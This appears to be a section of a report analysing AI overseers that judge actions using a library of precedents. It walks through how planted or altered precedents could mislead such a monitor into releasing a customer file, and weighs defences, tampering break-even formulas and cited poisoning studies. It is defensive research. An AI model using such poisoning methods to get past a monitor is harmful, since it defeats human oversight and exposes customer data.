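The remaining safeguard, linear sequential unmasking, comes from forensic science. An examiner studies crime scene evidence and records what it shows before seeing material from a suspect. The examiner may revise the record afterwards but must document each change. In the Mayfield case, such a record could have shown which details the examiners noticed only after studying Mayfield's print.

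An AI overseer could follow a similar procedure:

1. It judges the email using the rule and the available facts, and records a verdict, its confidence and any missing information.
2. The software retrieves precedents, and the overseer judges the email again.
3. If the verdict has changed, the overseer names the precedent responsible and the fact in the new email that makes it relevant.
4. The software logs both verdicts, the precedents with their versions and authors, and the reason for the change.

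Suppose the overseer first blocks the auditor's email, and the precedents then lead it to check the register. If it finds the address there, it has a good reason to change its verdict to "allow". If the address is missing and the overseer changes its verdict only because three past cases ended in "allow", the software can hold the email for a person to review.

The log would also help the company find a corrupted library. One changed verdict is weak evidence of corruption, since precedents are supposed to change some verdicts. But if the same four entries change dozens of verdicts from block to approve, and one account added all four last week, someone should investigate. The company can remove the suspect entries and judge the emails again, much as Gao and colleagues did to find out whether planted memories had caused an agent's behaviour.

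Changes to the library need their own log. Lu and colleagues keep versions of revised labels and list the cases that each policy change affects. People who can edit precedents shouldn't be able to edit the log. A log can't prevent a bad change, though, and it does little to restrain the company unless outsiders can inspect it.

No published study appears to have tested this full procedure on an AI overseer with a precedent library. The closest experiments test parts of it. She et al. compared monitors' verdicts with and without retrieved passages, which can reveal a change, but they didn't use the first verdict to control the second. Liu et al. found no sign that peer reviewers stayed anchored to their first scores, though those reviewers were people who had learned exactly what was wrong with the original material.

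Recording a verdict first could also anchor the overseer to it. When Lin and colleagues had AI judges write their own answers before grading, the judges' verdicts followed those answers more closely, which made their grading worse when the answers were often wrong. An overseer might similarly stick to a poor first verdict despite good precedents. The company could avoid this by running the second judgment in a fresh session that doesn't include the first, and using software to compare the two.

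Another option is to let precedents make a verdict stricter but not more lenient. Yang tested a similar rule, under which an AI judge could make the verdicts of simple filters stricter when it was confident, but could never relax them. On 630 actions of a familiar kind, the best version raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut the share of dangerous actions it missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, without adding false alarms. On the 189 less familiar actions, the filters were often too strict, and the rule prevented the judge from correcting them. The combination was right about 78% of the time, while the judge alone was right about 85% of the time.

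A one-way rule for precedents would have the same drawback. It would prevent false "allow" cases from getting the customer file released, but also prevent true ones from helping a real auditor. A narrower rule would let precedents turn "block" into "allow" only when the overseer has confirmed the deciding fact outside the library, as it can with the register. The extra judgment roughly doubles model calls, so a company might use that judgment only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending customer data to an outside address.

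## When the benefit outweighs the risk

Safeguards make false precedents rarer but don't eliminate them, so a company has to decide how much tampering it could accept before its overseer would do better without precedents.

### The break-even point

Suppose an overseer judges a share $a_0$ of cases correctly without precedents and a share $a_1$ with accurate ones. Call a new case tampered if someone has planted or altered the precedents that the search returns for it, and let $a_2$ be the overseer's accuracy on those cases. If tampered cases make up a share *t* of all new cases, accuracy with the library is $(1-t)a_1+ta_2$. This is higher than $a_0$ as long as

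$$t<\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_1-a_2}$$

The top line is the gain from good precedents, and the bottom line is the gap between good and bad ones.

Yang's tests supply two of the values, 70% without precedents and 79% with precedents whose verdicts were true. Yang did not measure the third, so 10% serves here as an illustration. It describes precedents so misleading that the overseer gets nine in ten of the affected cases wrong. The limit is then

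$$\frac{0.79-0.70}{0.79-0.10}\approx 0.13$$

so the library pays if tampered cases make up less than 13% of the total. This is a share of new cases, not of stored entries. Eight false entries among 40,000 could spoil the verdict on every audit email and affect nothing else.

The 13% limit treats all mistakes as equally costly, but sending the customer file to a thief is far worse than delaying an ordinary email. Suppose a mistake on a tampered case costs *c* times as much as any other. The library gains $a_1-a_0$ on each untampered case and loses $a_0-a_2$ on each tampered one, so it pays when

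$$(1-t)(a_1-a_0) > c\,t\,(a_0-a_2)$$

With *c* = 20, another illustrative value, the limit falls to about 0.7%, or one case in 134.

Both calculations assume that the overseer would get 70% of the tampered cases right without precedents. But a thief picks requests that look genuine, so the overseer might get only 40% right even without them. The library would then do less additional harm, and the 0.7% limit would rise to about 1.5%.

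### How much the limit varies

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three quantities on the same tasks, but it tested models doing the work rather than overseers judging it. Most of the tests gave a model no guidance, a useful plan or a misleading plan. Another had the model answer questions with no stored notes, accurate notes or false notes. The last column applies the first break-even formula to some of the results.

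| Model and task | No guidance | Good guidance | Bad guidance | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mathematics | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 13% |
| GLM 5.2, mathematics | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, using software tools | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 53% |
| GLM 5.2, using software tools | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 88% |
| Open model, answering from stored notes | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 87% |

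The limits range from 0% to 88%, so a company can't use the limit from someone else's system. It has to test its own overseer with good precedents, with bad ones, and with none.

The assumed accuracy of 10% may be too pessimistic for many attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), false entries in a store of building regulations lowered a system's accuracy by 21.6 points, to 68%. A loss of that size would raise the limit in Yang's example from 13% to about 42%. But the system's confidence was a poor warning of errors, since answers with its top confidence rating were right 91% of the time with the clean store and 62% with the poisoned one.

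The harm also depends on what else the search returns. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models given only a false passage chose the right answer 18% of the time on average, and adding a correct passage raised this to 77%. The false passage misled them more often when it came before the correct one. A thief's precedent is likely to come first, because search results usually begin with the closest match.

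### When an adversary chooses the cases

Suppose the company's overseer judges 100,000 emails a year, all as hard as Yang's test actions, and a thief corrupts the precedents for one of them. That is 0.001% of the emails, far below either limit. By the earlier figures, the library prevents about 9,000 ordinary mistakes and raises the chance of losing the file by 60 percentage points. The company benefits overall unless losing the file would do more harm than 15,000 ordinary mistakes, which it might if the file lists every customer.

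Average accuracy would rise by nine points in either case. It counts the stolen file the same as any delayed email, even though the thief chooses which email to target based on its value.

The tampered share can also change quickly. A thief who succeeds once has a reason to try again, so last month's share is a poor predictor of next month's. *The Price of Safety* (2026) also points out that content someone plants in an agent's memory in one session can resurface in later ones. A company should therefore estimate the most damage someone could do before anyone notices, using the cases they can reach, and compare that with the everyday gain.

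### Whether the power to correct is the power to mislead

The formula uses separate numbers for the benefit of good precedents and the harm of bad ones, but the two may be linked. False precedents might change an overseer's right verdicts as easily as good precedents change its wrong ones, in which case any library that can correct the overseer could also mislead it.

An overseer bound by precedent can't use its own knowledge to reject a false case. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who held that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges "follow decisions they do not agree with". The voting system built by Lu and colleagues was about as accurate under a new policy as under the old one once its cases carried the new labels. It counts only the labels, so dishonest labels would have changed its decisions just as easily.

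Training a model to resist bad guidance can also make good guidance less useful. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to solve problems correctly despite misleading plans. Bad plans lowered its score on 30 competition mathematics problems by 20 points before the training and by 7 afterwards. But good plans, which had raised its score by 13 points, now lowered it by 3. After further training that rewarded only correct answers, good plans raised the score by 7 points, but bad plans lowered it by 17. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

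The same training had a better trade-off on an online shopping task. It cut the harm from bad plans from 9.8 points to 0.6 and the benefit of good ones from 10.4 to 2.8. This raises the break-even share, the proportion of plans that can be bad before the model would do better alone, from 51% to 82%.

Other results count against a strict version of the claim. For GLM 5.2 on the software tasks, good plans added 17 points and bad ones removed only 2. The harm also depends on the model's strength. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a mathematics problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On one set of ten problems, the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%.

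More capable models aren't always better at resisting wrong labels or answers. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues in which larger models could follow examples with reversed labels, although a 2022 study by Min and colleagues found that random labels often made little difference. Many AI judges override false reference answers, but GPT-5 rarely does. Lee and colleagues also found that the reasoning version of one Qwen model followed false reference answers more faithfully than the ordinary version.

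Admission checks and searches can also stop false entries before they influence anything. In the monitor that Choi and colleagues attacked through false feedback, the search returned planted entries only 2% to 8% of the time, and a further check removed more than a third of those. Checks that read only the text are weaker. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that such a check caught only about 23% of planted passages in one dataset and just under half in another, because many were subtle rewrites of genuine passages.

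So the claim holds for any entry that an overseer must follow, or follows without checking. It can fail for a library as a whole if false entries are harder to add than true ones, or if the overseer verifies the fact that decides the case. Being able to verify that fact isn't enough, because the overseer may not do so. In Wang and colleagues' test with stored notes, the model could consult an archive but did so in only 66% of tasks when the notes were false, compared with 72% when they were accurate. Software should therefore require the overseer to look up the auditor's address before it follows an old "allow" decision.

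### Rules, fine-tuning and no added context

A company that decides against using precedents still has to guide its overseer another way. It can write better rules, fine-tune the model (train it further on the company's own decisions), or rely on the model and its existing instructions.

| Method | Who can change it | How visible a change is | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent library | Anyone who can edit it, and sometimes the people whose cases enter it | Low, unless the company logs every edit | Minutes to hours |
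| Written rules | Staff who set policy | High, because people can compare two short texts | Minutes, once staff agree on the wording |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever supplies the training data or runs the training | Low, because nobody can read the change in the model | Often weeks |
| No added context | The model's developer | Low, unless the company tests each new version | When the developer updates the model |

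Written rules are the safest choice whenever a rule can express the decision. Staff can trace a blocked action to a particular rule, and a thief would have to change a text that many people read. But someone has to write the rules in advance, and Hart wrote that anyone who does this has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The company can't foresee every kind of request, and may not know what it wants until it sees one.

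Precedents can help here without staying in the library permanently. If twenty past cases all depended on whether an address was in the register, staff can write a rule for that check and remove the cases. Yang's system similarly automates the step of turning verdicts into rules when the actions share a fixed dangerous pattern. In a simulation, the share of actions that needed an AI judge fell from 50% to 44%.

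With fine-tuning, there is no store of precedents for an attacker to edit between verdicts, and staff can inspect a fixed set of training cases beforehand. But people can also tamper with training data, and the resulting errors are harder to trace and slower to fix than a bad precedent. Fine-tuning therefore suits decisions that are numerous and stable. The moderation experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that it handles changing policies poorly, although their trained model may not have received the new labels.

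An overseer without added context loses the benefit of precedents but still faces some risks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and includes attacks that work through the item the judge is assessing. Such an attack affects only that item, whereas a planted precedent can affect every similar case until someone removes it.

The library's main advantage over fine-tuning is that it can be repaired quickly, but the repair has to remove the false case from the overseer's input. Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft lowered most models' accuracy even when the prompt explicitly labeled it as wrong, so marking a case "overruled" may not be enough.

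### Three kinds of library

The case for using precedents is strongest when only staff can edit the library, because few cases are then likely to be tampered with. Most of the remaining risk comes from insiders, stolen passwords and repeated honest mistakes. Twenty moderators labelled the posts that Lu and colleagues used. If they had divided the library's 40,000 cases equally, each would have labelled 2,000, and the eight false entries that can decide a vote would be 0.4% of one moderator's work. The company should therefore have a second person approve any precedent that could release customer data. One reviewer can handle cases where a mistake would do little harm.

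If a library grows from the overseer's own verdicts and nothing checks them, the margin is much smaller. The table applies both formulas to Yang's results, again assuming 10% accuracy on tampered cases.

| Verdicts in the library | Accuracy | Limit with equal costs | Limit if tampered cases cost 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI judge's own, unchecked | 72% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| True verdicts | 79% | 13% | 0.7% |
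| Those on which two AI judges agreed | 84% | 19% | 1.2% |

These limits are rough, because the accuracies come from only 98 actions. But even a little tampering could cancel a gain of two points, and outsiders have more ways to tamper with this kind of library. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which attackers altered an agent's memory just by sending it queries. According to Pan and colleagues, an attacker can also influence feedback and the outputs of an agent's tools.

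Two judges can agree on a mistake. A library of verdicts they agreed on is therefore reasonable for sorting routine emails, but for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, a verdict should become a precedent only after someone has confirmed the outcome.

The break-even formula is least useful when the parties being judged can add cases to the library, because they then influence how many cases are tampered with and which ones. They could slant the library just by choosing which decisions to appeal. Suppose the overseer blocks 1,000 emails from the office agent, 100 of them wrongly. The firm that sells the agent appeals 60 of the wrong blocks and wins every time. If the library stores only appeals, it holds 60 correct "allow" cases and no "block" cases. A random sample of 60 blocked emails would have produced about 6 "allow" cases and 54 "block" cases.

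The company could therefore let the firm appeal, but choose the precedents itself by reviewing a random sample of all blocked emails. If it can't do that, it should keep the cases the firm submits out of decisions about customer data and use them to find gaps in its written rules. The firm's appeals could still lead to a change, but staff would have to approve it as a written rule that everyone can read.
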